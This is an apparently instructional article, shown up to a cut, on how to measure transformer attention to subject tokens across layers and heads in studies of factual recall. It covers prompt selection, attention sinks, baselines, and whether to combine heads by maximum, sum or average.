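# Attention to subject tokens across the layers and heads of transformer language models: how to measure it and what it shows about factual recall

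## How attention carries information about a subject to the answer

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. GPT-2, GPT-J, Llama 3 and Qwen3 all use the transformer design, and their developers have published their weights, the numbers set by training. Given the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", such a model will usually rank "France" at or near the top. The text doesn't mention France, so the fact has to come from the weights. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out which computations the weights implement, call this factual recall. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) includes this prompt among its examples.

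The words that identify the country as France rather than Peru are at the start of the prompt, but the model makes its prediction at the end, at the word "of". Attention is the operation that carries information from one place in the text to another. Its strength is a number between 0 and 1 that anyone with the model's weights can record while the model runs. How to interpret that number depends on the computations around it.

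### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Transformers process text as tokens, pieces drawn from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries in GPT-2 and GPT-J. A common word is usually one token, while rarer names are split into several. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name is split into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". If "Eiffel" is one token, the running prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", has eight tokens.

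At each of these eight positions the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in GPT-J). The vector starts out as the token's embedding, which comes from a table and is the same wherever the token occurs. It then passes through the layers, 28 in GPT-J and 48 in the largest GPT-2, and every layer adds two things to it:

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $x_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the output of the layer's attention sublayer, and $m_i^{l}$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, a small conventional neural network. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer writes into it stays there for later layers to read, unless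 one of them deletes it by writing its negative.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix. This gives a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model then converts the scores into probabilities. The model predicts the next token from this vector alone. In the running prompt, it is the vector at "of", the prediction position.

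The MLP sublayer cannot bring information to that position from other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, defines the sublayer as a network that acts on each position "separately and identically". It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Many researchers interpret this as a kind of memory. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this view, each neuron has one set of weights that detects a pattern in the incoming vector and another that it adds to the stream in proportion to the pattern's strength. An MLP could store the fact about the tower this way, but the MLPs at "of" can use only what the stream at "of" already contains.

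Elhage and colleagues note that a transformer with no layers can only predict the next token from the present one. Adding MLPs without attention would not help much. At "of", the model would still give the same answer for the Eiffel Tower as for the Great Wall, since no information about either name would reach that position. Everything the subject contributes to the answer therefore has to pass through an attention sublayer. Geva and colleagues build their experiments on this premise, which is also why attention to the subject is a natural thing to measure.

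Information about the Eiffel Tower could also take an indirect route, moving from "Tower" to "country" in one layer and from "country" to "of" in a later one. Chughtai and colleagues, who worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, attribute some of their results to this kind of relay. A head at "of" that attends to "country" may be picking up information about the tower, and measuring only the attention from "of" to the tower's name would miss it.

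### What one attention head computes

An attention sublayer consists of several heads that run in parallel, sixteen per layer in GPT-J. Each has its own four weight matrices: query ($W_Q$), key ($W_K$), value ($W_V$) and output ($W_O$). To find how much position $i$ attends to an earlier position $j$, the head computes a query vector from the stream at $i$ and a key vector from the stream at $j$, and takes their dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, slightly unpacked, the attention weight is

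$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{t \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}, \qquad q_i = x_i^{l-1} W_Q, \quad k_j = x_j^{l-1} W_K$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. (The formula leaves out biases, normalisation and the encoding of word order.) Because of the division, a head's weights from one position are all positive and add up to 1.

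Suppose that for some head at "of" the scaled dot product is 3 for "Tower", 1 for the opening "The", and 0 for the six other tokens. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and six times 1, which makes 28.8 in total. "Tower" then gets a weight of 0.70, "The" gets 0.09, and the others get 0.03 each. The three tokens of the name together receive 0.83. That total is the head's subject attention: the weight from the prediction position $n$ to the subject tokens $S$, added over those tokens,

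$$A^{l,h} = \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{n,j}^{l,h}$$

for head $h$ of layer $l$.

The weights then decide how much of each position goes into the head's output:

$$o_i^{l,h} = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}^{l,h}\; x_j^{l-1}\, W_V^{l,h} W_O^{l,h}$$

The outputs of all the heads in the layer add up to the attention term $a_i^{l}$ of the residual stream. Each head's output is itself a sum over source positions, so one can also split it by token to isolate the contribution from "Tower".

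The query and key matrices appear only in the formula for the attention weight, so they determine how much the head attends to each token. The value and output matrices appear only in the second formula and determine what information the head passes on from those tokens. Elhage and colleagues call these two parts the QK circuit and the OV circuit, and later work, such as *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), has kept the names. To show that the two circuits can be studied separately, Elhage and colleagues propose running a model twice, recording all attention weights on the first run and holding them fixed on the second. In a model without MLPs, the second run then computes a linear function of the input tokens.

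They also found a small defect caused by the division between the QK and OV circuits. In a model with a single attention layer, if one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit then raises the probability of "mind" and "bay", but neither circuit can match the preposition to the noun.

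An attention weight of 0.70 on "Tower" is a fact about the QK circuit, so it doesn't show what the head writes. The weight would be 0.70 whether the head wrote a vector that favours "France", one that carries information about iron, or one too short to matter much.

### Subject, relation and object

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) represents a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, and much of the later literature has adopted this scheme. In the running prompt, the subject is "The Eiffel Tower", the relation is "is in the country of", and the object, which the model has to supply, is "France". Some authors call the object the "attribute".

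Neither the subject nor the relation determines the answer alone. Chughtai and colleagues list "Paris", "iron" and "Gustave" as other words associated with the Eiffel Tower, and "Pakistan", "China" and "Sudan" as other words that could follow the relation. "France" fits both lists. Attention to the subject can therefore explain only part of a correct answer, since something also has to convey that the answer should be a country.

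Two positions matter more than the rest because the sums above run only over $j \le i$, so no position receives anything from a later one. At "Eiffel", the subject could still be the band Eiffel 65. The last subject token, "Tower", is the first position where the model can use the whole name, so a vector that represents this particular landmark can form only there or at a later position.

The same rule prevents the subject tokens from attending to a relation that comes after them. The vector at "Tower" is therefore identical whether the prompt continues with "is in the country of" or "is made of". If the model gathers facts about the tower at that position, it does so without information about which fact the prompt requires. This restriction does not apply when the relation comes first, as in "The country that contains the Eiffel Tower is".

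Meng and colleagues found experimental support for focusing on these two positions. Their method, causal tracing, corrupts the subject's embeddings so that the model loses the answer, then restores one internal state at a time to measure how far the answer recovers. Across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, the most effective states to restore were at the last subject token in the middle layers and at the last prompt token in the late layers. They found the late site unsurprising, since the prediction comes directly from it, but the early site at the subject token was a new finding.

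### Four senses of "where recall happens"

The question of where a model recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in France can mean any of four things, and results that seem to conflict sometimes address different ones.

One question is which weights store the fact before the model sees any prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed the MLP weights of the middle layers, and supported the idea by editing one such matrix so that the model gave a new, false answer. But a successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact is stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and found that edits worked no better at the layers where causal tracing had located the fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

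A model may not store a fact in a single place. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched four models for small sets of heads and MLP neurons whose removal makes the model lose one fact in one question format. They tested several relations, including the country of a landmark, and found different sets for different formats, so a model could lose a fact in open questions but keep it in multiple choice. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing a set cut accuracy by 29% to 89% on its own format and by no more than 8% on other formats or other facts. Their procedure forced the sets apart, but the sets were almost disjoint even without that constraint.

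Lookup is the point in a run at which the fact enters the vector at the last subject token. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for MLP neurons that respond strongly and steadily to one well-known entity across many prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best such neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of 200 entities. When they reversed and amplified the neuron for Barack Obama, a normalised score for recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The causal effects were weaker in the six other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

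Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, object that "retrieval" lacks a clear definition, because it could mean a gradual build-up or the moment at which the vector becomes sufficient. They asked which layers the subject's vector must pass through for the model to answer correctly. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they skipped as many layers as possible and filled the gaps with vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, often not adjacent ones, and most had at least one alternative set of layers, deeper and longer, that also sufficed. These results may be compatible with the single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B if an early neuron determines which entity the name refers to and later layers supply the particular facts, though neither study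 tests this directly.

Transfer, the sense closest to attention, concerns the layers in which heads move information from the subject to the prediction position. Geva and colleagues distinguish it from the other senses. They point out that causal tracing finds where information is located, whereas their own method finds where it propagates by blocking attention between chosen positions. In their three-step account of recall, the subject's vector first accumulates facts, then the relation reaches the prediction position, and finally attention extracts the requested fact.

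The usual tool for finding when the answer becomes readable at the prediction position is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate vector as if it were the final one and shows which tokens rank highest. The answer can become readable well after the model looks it up. Geva and colleagues examined the layers of GPT-2 in which the model's eventual answer was the top token in the attention output at the prediction position. In the subject's vector at the same point, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so any information that vector held about the answer was not yet encoded as a prediction of the next token.

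Subject attention bears most directly on the transfer of information from the subject. GPT-J has 16 heads in each of 28 layers, so a single prompt yields 448 values of subject attention. The first question is how to combine the 16 values in each layer into one number, so that they can be plotted as a curve over the layers. A layer in which one head gives the subject 0.9 and the rest give it nothing has a larger maximum than a layer in which all 16 give it 0.2, but a smaller sum (0.9 versus 3.2). The second question is whether a peak in the middle layers marks only where information leaves the subject, or also indicates where the model stores the fact, looks it up, or first has the answer in readable form.

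## Choosing the prompts, positions and baselines

A head's measured attention to the subject depends on the prompt, the position the attention comes from, and which tokens count as the subject. Some of these choices can create or hide a middle-layer peak even before anyone combines results across heads.

### Which prompts to keep

Meng et al. and Geva et al. kept only prompts that the model answers correctly, since a model that gives a wrong answer may not be recalling anything. Researchers differ on what counts as correct. Chughtai et al. accepted a prompt if the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens, though it usually ranked first. They also tried to avoid prompts with several right answers ("The Eiffel Tower is in" allows both "Paris" and "France") and prompts whose answer the model could copy from the subject, such as a prompt about which city the Sydney Opera House is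 in. This left them with 106 prompts across ten relations.

A model can answer correctly without recalling the fact. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, note that a model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has memorised the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. They inspected the 1,209 statements in Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The model probably relied on shortcuts of this kind for 510 of them, and 365 concerned subjects too obscure for it to have memorised.

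Their own filter for exact recall is much stricter. The answer must be among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the question, the wording must not hint at the answer, and the subject must be popular on Wikipedia. Only 191 facts passed for GPT-2 XL. For these facts, the middle-layer MLPs mattered most, as in earlier work, while guesses and shortcuts depended heavily on late MLPs at the last position. A layer curve averaged over all "correct" prompts may therefore mix different computations.

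Discarding the prompts a model gets wrong makes it impossible to compare its attention in successes and failures. *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison and found less attention to the subject in the failures. One of its datasets has 13,631 prompts about the birth years of basketball players, and Llama 2 7B answered 18% of them correctly. Keeping only those would discard more than four fifths of the data. It would also leave mostly famous players, because accuracy rises with popularity. It seems better to keep both correct and incorrect answers and plot them separately.

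Templates should also vary, or a quirk of one wording will look like a property of the relation. Saynova and colleagues used at least five templates per relation, such as "[X] was born in" and "[X] is originally from", but all of them put the subject first. CounterFact also has prompts like "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", where the name ends right before the prediction position and its tokens can attend to the relation. Neither is true of "Mahmoud Fawzi has a citizenship from", so the two orders should be plotted as separate curves.

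Natural text is harder to use, because the words that express the relation may come after the answer. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, therefore showed the model the whole sentence with the subject and object blanked out and asked it to write the completed version. In sentences that name the object before the subject, they blanked out only the object, because the model would otherwise have had to recall the subject. Showing the whole sentence first puts the full relation before the answer, but it also makes the prompt longer, so attention is divided among more tokens.

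### Which position to measure from

The prediction position is the obvious one to study. Chughtai and colleagues sorted the heads that act on this position by whether their effect on the answer comes mostly from the subject tokens, mostly from the relation tokens, or from both. In Pythia-2.8b, the heads that draw on the relation generally promoted the same set of answers regardless of the subject.

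This was not always true in the larger Pythia-6.9b. One head in layer 26 raised the logit of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation tokens. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from the relation tokens to the name, the head favored the same sports for every player, which showed that the facts about each player had reached it through the relation tokens.

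One can also detect such relays by measuring attention from each relation token to the subject. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", this gives five values per head, one each for "is", "in", "the", "country" and "of". A grid with positions on one axis and layers on the other is better than a sum, because the sum could exceed 1 and "is" may attend to "Tower" only because the two are adjacent.

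For a route with two steps, the weights multiply. If "country" gives "Tower" a weight of 0.4 and "of" gives "country" a weight of 0.5 in a later layer, the product for the route is 0.2. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on how strongly one token can influence another. The limit depends on the sum of such products over all routes. Because it is only an upper limit, a large product shows that information could have travelled along that route but doesn't show that it did.

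### How to count the tokens of a name

Suppose a head gives the three tokens of a name attention weights of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. Its subject attention is 0.30 if we take the last token's weight or the largest weight, 0.45 if we add the weights, and 0.15 if we average them. The table compares this case with others.

| Weights on the name's tokens | Last token | Sum | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
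| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.05, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Only the sum stays the same when a tokenizer splits one word into three tokens and the head spreads the same total attention over them. But the sum is higher for longer names even when the head doesn't favor the name. In the last row, the head gives every token in the prompt about 0.03, so a five-token name gets 0.15, five times as much as a one-token name would.

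Name length biases the maximum in two opposite directions. The maximum falls when a fixed total is split over more tokens, as in the first two rows. But if the weights vary at random, it tends to rise with length, because the largest of five random numbers is usually larger than the largest of two. The mean is too low for long names in which only one token matters.

Counting only the last token, which can draw on the whole name, avoids the problem of length, but it fails when the head attends mostly to another token in the name. In an appendix, Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that for the basketball player Kelly Oubre Jr., Llama 2 7B gave very little attention to "Jr." and most to "Oubre", a pattern like that in the third row of the table. They agree that the last token usually gets the most attention, but they took the maximum over all the name's tokens because of cases like this and because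 it isn't always clear which part of a name is its core.

Sometimes it is unclear which span of text is the subject. One sentence used by Popovič and Färber begins "Jörmungandr, alternately referred to as the Midgard Serpent or World Serpent". The dataset marks "World Serpent" as the subject, but in Llama 3.1 8B the decisive signal came from "Jörmungandr", and apparently not from its last token. In another sentence, "Bourne's father Bob Bourne won the Stanley Cup four times as a centre", the dataset marks "Bob Bourne", but the signal pointed to "Bourne's father". Popovič and Färber consider both readings defensible in each case.

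These two examples come from a probe rather than raw attention weights. Popovič and Färber trained this simple classifier to predict the relation from the heads' outputs, then traced its decisions back to tokens. An attention measure restricted to the marked span could still miss the same information. Short prompts that name the subject once avoid this problem. In longer texts, every alias and description of the subject should be counted as part of the subject, or at least have its own curve.

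For most purposes, the best default seems to be to sum attention over the subject tokens, plot attention to the last subject token beside it, and separate names of different lengths. If the two curves diverge, the heads are attending to earlier parts of the name.

### The first token

The running prompt begins with "The Eiffel Tower", so "The" is the first token of both the subject and the prompt. This is a problem because many heads put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is.

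Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named this pattern the attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They trace it to the rule that a head's attention weights must add up to 1. Even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere, and the first tokens are convenient because every later position can attend to them. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that the first token never receives information from any other token, which makes it a stable place for surplus attention.

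The meaning of the first token hardly matters. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama 2 13B on a long book while letting it attend to only 1,024 tokens at a time. With the most recent 1,024 tokens, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. With the book's first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed tokens in those positions but not those particular ones.

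*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured the attention sink in the smallest GPT-2. In texts of 40 tokens, later positions gave the first position an average of 0.563 of their attention across all heads in layers 4 to 11 of 12. Erasing the first token's identity left this average at 0.561, but giving the first position the second's position code cut it to 0.017.

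In GPT-2, a prompt that opens with the subject can turn the subject into an attention sink. A sum or maximum over "The Eiffel Tower" would then include attention that "The" receives only because it comes first. Putting a few words before the subject helps avoid this. Chughtai and colleagues put "Fact:" in front of their prompts, although they did it because it slightly improved the answers. One extra token may not be enough, since Xiao and colleagues found that several models use more than one initial token as a sink.

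Many newer models add a special marker at the start of every text, and this marker takes over as the attention sink. Researchers should leave it in if the model always had it in training. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the marker always in first position and then removed it. The share of heads with a sink fell from 91% to almost zero, but the models' predictions also became much worse, so attention measured without the marker would come from a model that no longer works properly.

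An attention sink outside the subject still reduces attention to the subject. Barbero and colleagues counted the heads in Llama 3.1 that give the start marker at least 0.8 of their attention on average, and found that they make up 46% of heads in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. These heads can average at most 0.2 on the subject. Lower average subject attention in a larger model may therefore reflect stronger sinks.

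The sink also varies with depth, which could by itself produce a middle-layer peak in subject attention. Barbero and colleagues found that it dominated heads in the middle layers much less. Suppose a head in every layer gives the subject half of the attention not taken by the first token. If the first token takes 0.9 in a late layer and 0.4 in a middle layer, subject attention is 0.05 in the late layer and 0.30 in the middle one, even though the subject's share of the remaining attention is the same in both.

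Dividing by the attention left over after the first token removes this effect:

$$\tilde{A}^{l,h} = \frac{A^{l,h}}{1 - \alpha_{n,1}^{l,h}}$$

The result is 0.5 in both layers of the example. (If the first token belongs to the subject, it has to be removed from the numerator too.) But renormalising inflates the scores of nearly idle heads. A head that gives the first token 0.98 and the subject 0.015 scores 0.75, although almost nothing from the subject enters its output.

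Raw weights are the right choice for measuring how much of the subject goes into a head's output, because the model uses them. Renormalised weights show how a head divides its attention among the other tokens once the sink is excluded. It makes sense to plot both, and to omit from the renormalised curve any head with less than, say, 0.1 of its attention outside the sink.

The analysis should still include the first token, and reporting its attention weight as a separate curve takes little extra work. In a head of Gemma 7B that Barbero and colleagues examined, the start marker had the smallest value vector, so attending to it changed little. This supports the view that the attention sink is a way for a head to do nothing. However, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the sink carries global information that shapes the output.

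### What to compare the subject with

A subject attention of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing how much attention another phrase would have received in the same position. Distance alone affects the score. In Llama 2 7B, Xiao and colleagues found that the first two layers favour recent tokens and that the attention sink dominates in later layers.

A fair comparison for the subject is a phrase of the same length at the same distance from the prediction position. Two phrases can't occupy the same place in one prompt, so the comparison needs two prompts, such as "Beside the stone bridge, the Eiffel Tower is in the country of" and "The Eiffel Tower beside the stone bridge is in the country of". If every word is one token, "the Eiffel Tower" in the first prompt has the same length and distance from the prediction position as "the stone bridge" in the second, so neither factor can explain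 a difference in attention between them.

This baseline does not separate attention to a known entity from attention to any name in the subject's place. To do that, the comparison should be with a name the model doesn't know. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested Gemma 2 on facts about players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. In the vector at a name's last token, they found directions that respond to unknown names, including altered ones such as "Michael Joordan". These directions suppressed the attention of later heads that normally carry facts to the prediction position. Subtracting attention to unknown names should therefore isolate a part that depends on whether the model recognises the subject.

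An invented name may split into more tokens than the real one, which brings back the bias from length, so the token counts have to match. An invented name also carries information. Saynova and colleagues gave models made-up names and still collected thousands of confident answers, apparently based on cues such as how the name sounds. A French-sounding name is therefore a poor baseline for a question about France.

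### Plotting the curve

Models differ in depth, so their layer numbers are not directly comparable. Layer 16 is halfway through Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, but only a fifth of the way through Llama 2 70B, which has 80. Relative depth puts both models on a scale from 0 to 1. Some authors number the first layer 0 and others 1. This choice shifts a curve along this scale by about 0.08 in a 12-layer model and about 0.01 in an 80-layer one, so a paper should state which convention it uses.

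Layers at the same relative depth can serve different functions in different models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLPs matter most for recall in GPT-type models, while attention sublayers matter more in Qwen-type models.

The plot should also show how much prompts differ. An average of 0.4 could mean every prompt is near 0.4, or half are at 0.8 and half at zero. In one plot, Ran-Milo and colleagues draw the median with a band from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which would distinguish the two cases. A standard error would not distinguish them, because it describes the precision of the average and shrinks as prompts are added. Averaging can also distort the curve's shape. If each prompt peaks sharply but in a different layer, the average is a low, broad hump that matches none of them, so the distribution of peak layers is worth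 plotting as well.

Paraphrases of one fact are not independent observations. The 191 facts that passed the strict filter of Saynova and colleagues for GPT-2 XL correspond to 1,322 prompts, and treating those prompts as separate cases would make the curve look more certain than it is. It is safer to average over the paraphrases of each fact first and then show the spread over facts.

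## Combining the heads of a layer: maximum, sum or average

The simplest ways to combine the subject attention of a layer's heads into one number are to take the largest value, add the values up, or average them. For layer $l$ with $H$ heads, this gives the head maximum, the head sum and the head average:

$$M^{l} = \max_{h} A^{l,h}, \qquad T^{l} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{l,h}, \qquad \bar{A}^{l} = \frac{T^{l}}{H}$$

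The head maximum shows whether a layer contains a head that puts most of its attention on the subject. One such head is enough to bring the maximum close to 1, regardless of where the other heads attend.

The head average is the fraction of a layer's attention that goes to the subject. Each head's weights add up to 1, so a layer with eight heads has eight units of attention in total. The head sum is the number of those units that go to the subject. A sum of 1.6 is equivalent to 1.6 heads attending only to the subject.

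If every layer of a model has the same number of heads, its sum and average curves have the same shape, but the choice between them matters when comparing models. If a layer of eight heads gained eight more that put no attention on the subject, its average would halve, while its maximum and sum would stay the same. If the new heads instead attended to the subject in the same way as the existing ones, the sum would double and the average would stay the same.

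### Where the maximum and the sum disagree

The table shows four invented layers with eight heads each. The last three columns, discussed below, are compromises between the maximum and the sum.

| Layer | Subject attention of the eight heads | Maximum | Sum | Average | Average of top two | Heads above 0.1 | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one at 0.80, seven at 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.73 |
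| B | eight at 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 8 | 0.00 |
| C | four at 0.80, four at 0.02 | 0.80 | 3.28 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.48 |
| D | one at 0.08, seven at 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.73 |

Layer A ranks above layer B by maximum but below it by sum. A is the layer to examine if the model moves the fact with a single head, but B may matter more if the model adds up many small contributions. There is evidence for both patterns.

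*Do I Know This Entity?* supports looking for specialized heads. Ferrando and colleagues plotted attention from the last position to the last token of the name separately for each head of Gemma 2 2B. Two heads that extract facts, head 5 of layer 18 and head 3 of layer 20, attended much more to known names than to unknown ones. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) also identifies two heads, in layers 9 and 10, that attend mostly to the country's name when the prompt asks for its capital. Their attention to the name correlates with how strongly their output points towards that name in the vocabulary (0.77 and 0.90).

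*Summing Up The Facts* supports using the sum. Chughtai and colleagues found that several kinds of heads, together with the MLPs, each independently raise the score of the right answer. Their combined effect could produce the answer even though most of these mechanisms could not do so alone. The transformer also adds the outputs of a layer's heads, but summing attention weights is not equivalent to summing those outputs, because heads with equal weights can write vectors of very different lengths.

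### The maximum under noise

Suppose that no head in a layer favours the subject, and that each head's subject attention is a random number from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05. Most values are then small and a few are several times the mean. If the heads are independent, the expected maximum is

$$\mathbb{E}[M] = 0.05 \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{H}\right)$$

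The expected maximum is about 0.14 for 8 heads, 0.17 for 16 and 0.20 for 32, while the expected average is 0.05 in each case. A model with 32 heads per layer would therefore appear to have stronger specialist heads than one with 8, even though neither model has any.

If the maximum rises with the number of heads, some of that rise may not be noise. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model of attention with two to eight heads. With more heads, some specialised further and moved farther from the average direction. A larger maximum in a model with more heads per layer could therefore come from specialisation, chance or both, and the maximum alone isn't enough to tell which.

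The same bias can distort a curve within one model. If every head in an early layer gives the subject 0.05 of its attention, the maximum is 0.05. If the heads of a middle layer have the same mean but vary as in the example, the maximum rises to 0.20 with 32 heads. The plot would then show a middle-layer peak even though the subject gets the same average share of attention in both layers.

The independence assumption may also fail in recent models. In Qwen3 8B, the 32 heads of a layer share 8 sets of keys and values, an arrangement called grouped-query attention. Each head still has its own query, so there are 32 different attention weights for each source token. But the four heads that share the same keys may well produce similar weights. If the weights within each group were identical, the noise level would be that of 8 heads, so the actual level probably lies between 0.14 and 0.20.

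A control phrase matched to the subject in length and distance gives a better estimate of the noise than a formula. The attention each head gives to this phrase should be subtracted before taking the maximum across heads. Suppose one head gives 0.60 to both the subject and the control phrase because of their position, while another gives 0.50 to the subject and 0.05 to the control. The maximum is 0.60 for both phrases, so subtracting one maximum from the other gives zero and hides the second head's preference for the subject. Subtracting within each head first gives 0 and 0.45, so the maximum is 0.45. The order makes no difference for the sum. The largest of many differences is still biased upwards by chance, so it helps to choose the head using half of the prompts and report its value on the other half.

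The maximum also doesn't show how many heads attend strongly to the subject. Layers A and C both have a maximum of 0.80, but in C four heads attend strongly to the subject instead of one. Removing the top head might destroy the answer in A and do little in C. Similarly, *Pyramid Token Pruning for High-Resolution Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that in an image model's attention maps, the maximum over heads tended to miss some salient features because it followed the strongest responses of individual heads, while the mean gave a more balanced map.

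### Specialists and idle heads in the sum

Suppose a layer has 32 heads and each gives an unknown name an attention weight of 0.05, for a sum of 1.60. For a known name, one head gives 0.80 and the other 31 give 0.025 each. The sum is slightly lower, at about 1.58, even though one head puts most of its attention on the known name.

*Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026), a study of video generation, tracked an attention score for 448 heads during training. The score of 16 selected heads rose from 0.258 to 0.488, but the average over all heads fell from 0.252 to 0.110 because the other 432 heads fell from 0.252 to 0.096. The 16 heads were selected partly because their scores rose, so their rise is expected, but the example shows that an average can completely hide such a rise.

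In language models, the loss affects tools that use attention to search long texts. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) scored passages by how much attention they received from the question, then checked what share of the relevant passages were among the top-scoring ones. The table shows this recall, in percent, on a test made of long chat histories. Each selected set has 16 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

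| Heads averaged | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| 16 heads that copy from the text | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| 16 heads chosen by attention to relevant passages | 85.6 | 83.2 |

Averaging the best 16 heads worked better than averaging all heads, so the rest added mostly noise. But averaging all heads worked better than averaging a random 16, which suggests that the full average still contains some useful signal from specialists and weaker heads. These heads retrieve text from the prompt, and the averages cover the whole model, so the results may not apply to one layer's attention to a subject.

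Idle heads make the sum harder to interpret. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, while setting the output of heads they had classified as inactive to zero. On average, they could zero more than 12% of the heads in a given run and stay within 1% of the original accuracy.

Idle heads that use the first token as a sink lower the average but barely change the sum. Other idle heads attend to tokens whose value vectors are close to zero. If the subject is among those tokens, such a head raises the sum while adding almost nothing to the layer's output. It can't be identified from attention weights alone, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report that a test based on attention to the first token misses more than 7% of inactive heads. The length of a head's output relative to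 the other heads in its layer was the best single indicator in 8 of the 14 models. A reasonable precaution is to also compute the sum without heads whose output is shorter than, say, a tenth of the layer's average. These heads have to be identified separately for each prompt, because a head that is idle on one text may be active on another.

Even active heads may not belong in the same sum, because they can have opposite effects on the model's answer. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) examines GPT-2 small on prompts that state a false answer, which the model can either copy or override with the fact it has learned. In layer 10, heads 0 and 10 strongly promoted the false answer and head 7 suppressed it, yet all three attended mainly to that answer. Summing their attention to it would hide this difference. The false answer is not a subject token, but the same could happen with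 one.

Heads can also read different facts from one name. *InversionView* (2024) reconstructs the information in a head's output, and finds that most of 25 heads that attend to the subject move its most important attribute, such as a person's profession, but that different heads sometimes move different attributes. Chughtai and colleagues found heads that extract "basketball" from Michael Jordan's name even when the prompt asks for his country. Such a head raises the sum, and may set the maximum, without contributing to the answer. Comparing what the heads write, instead of how much they attend, can address this.

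### Averaging over prompts

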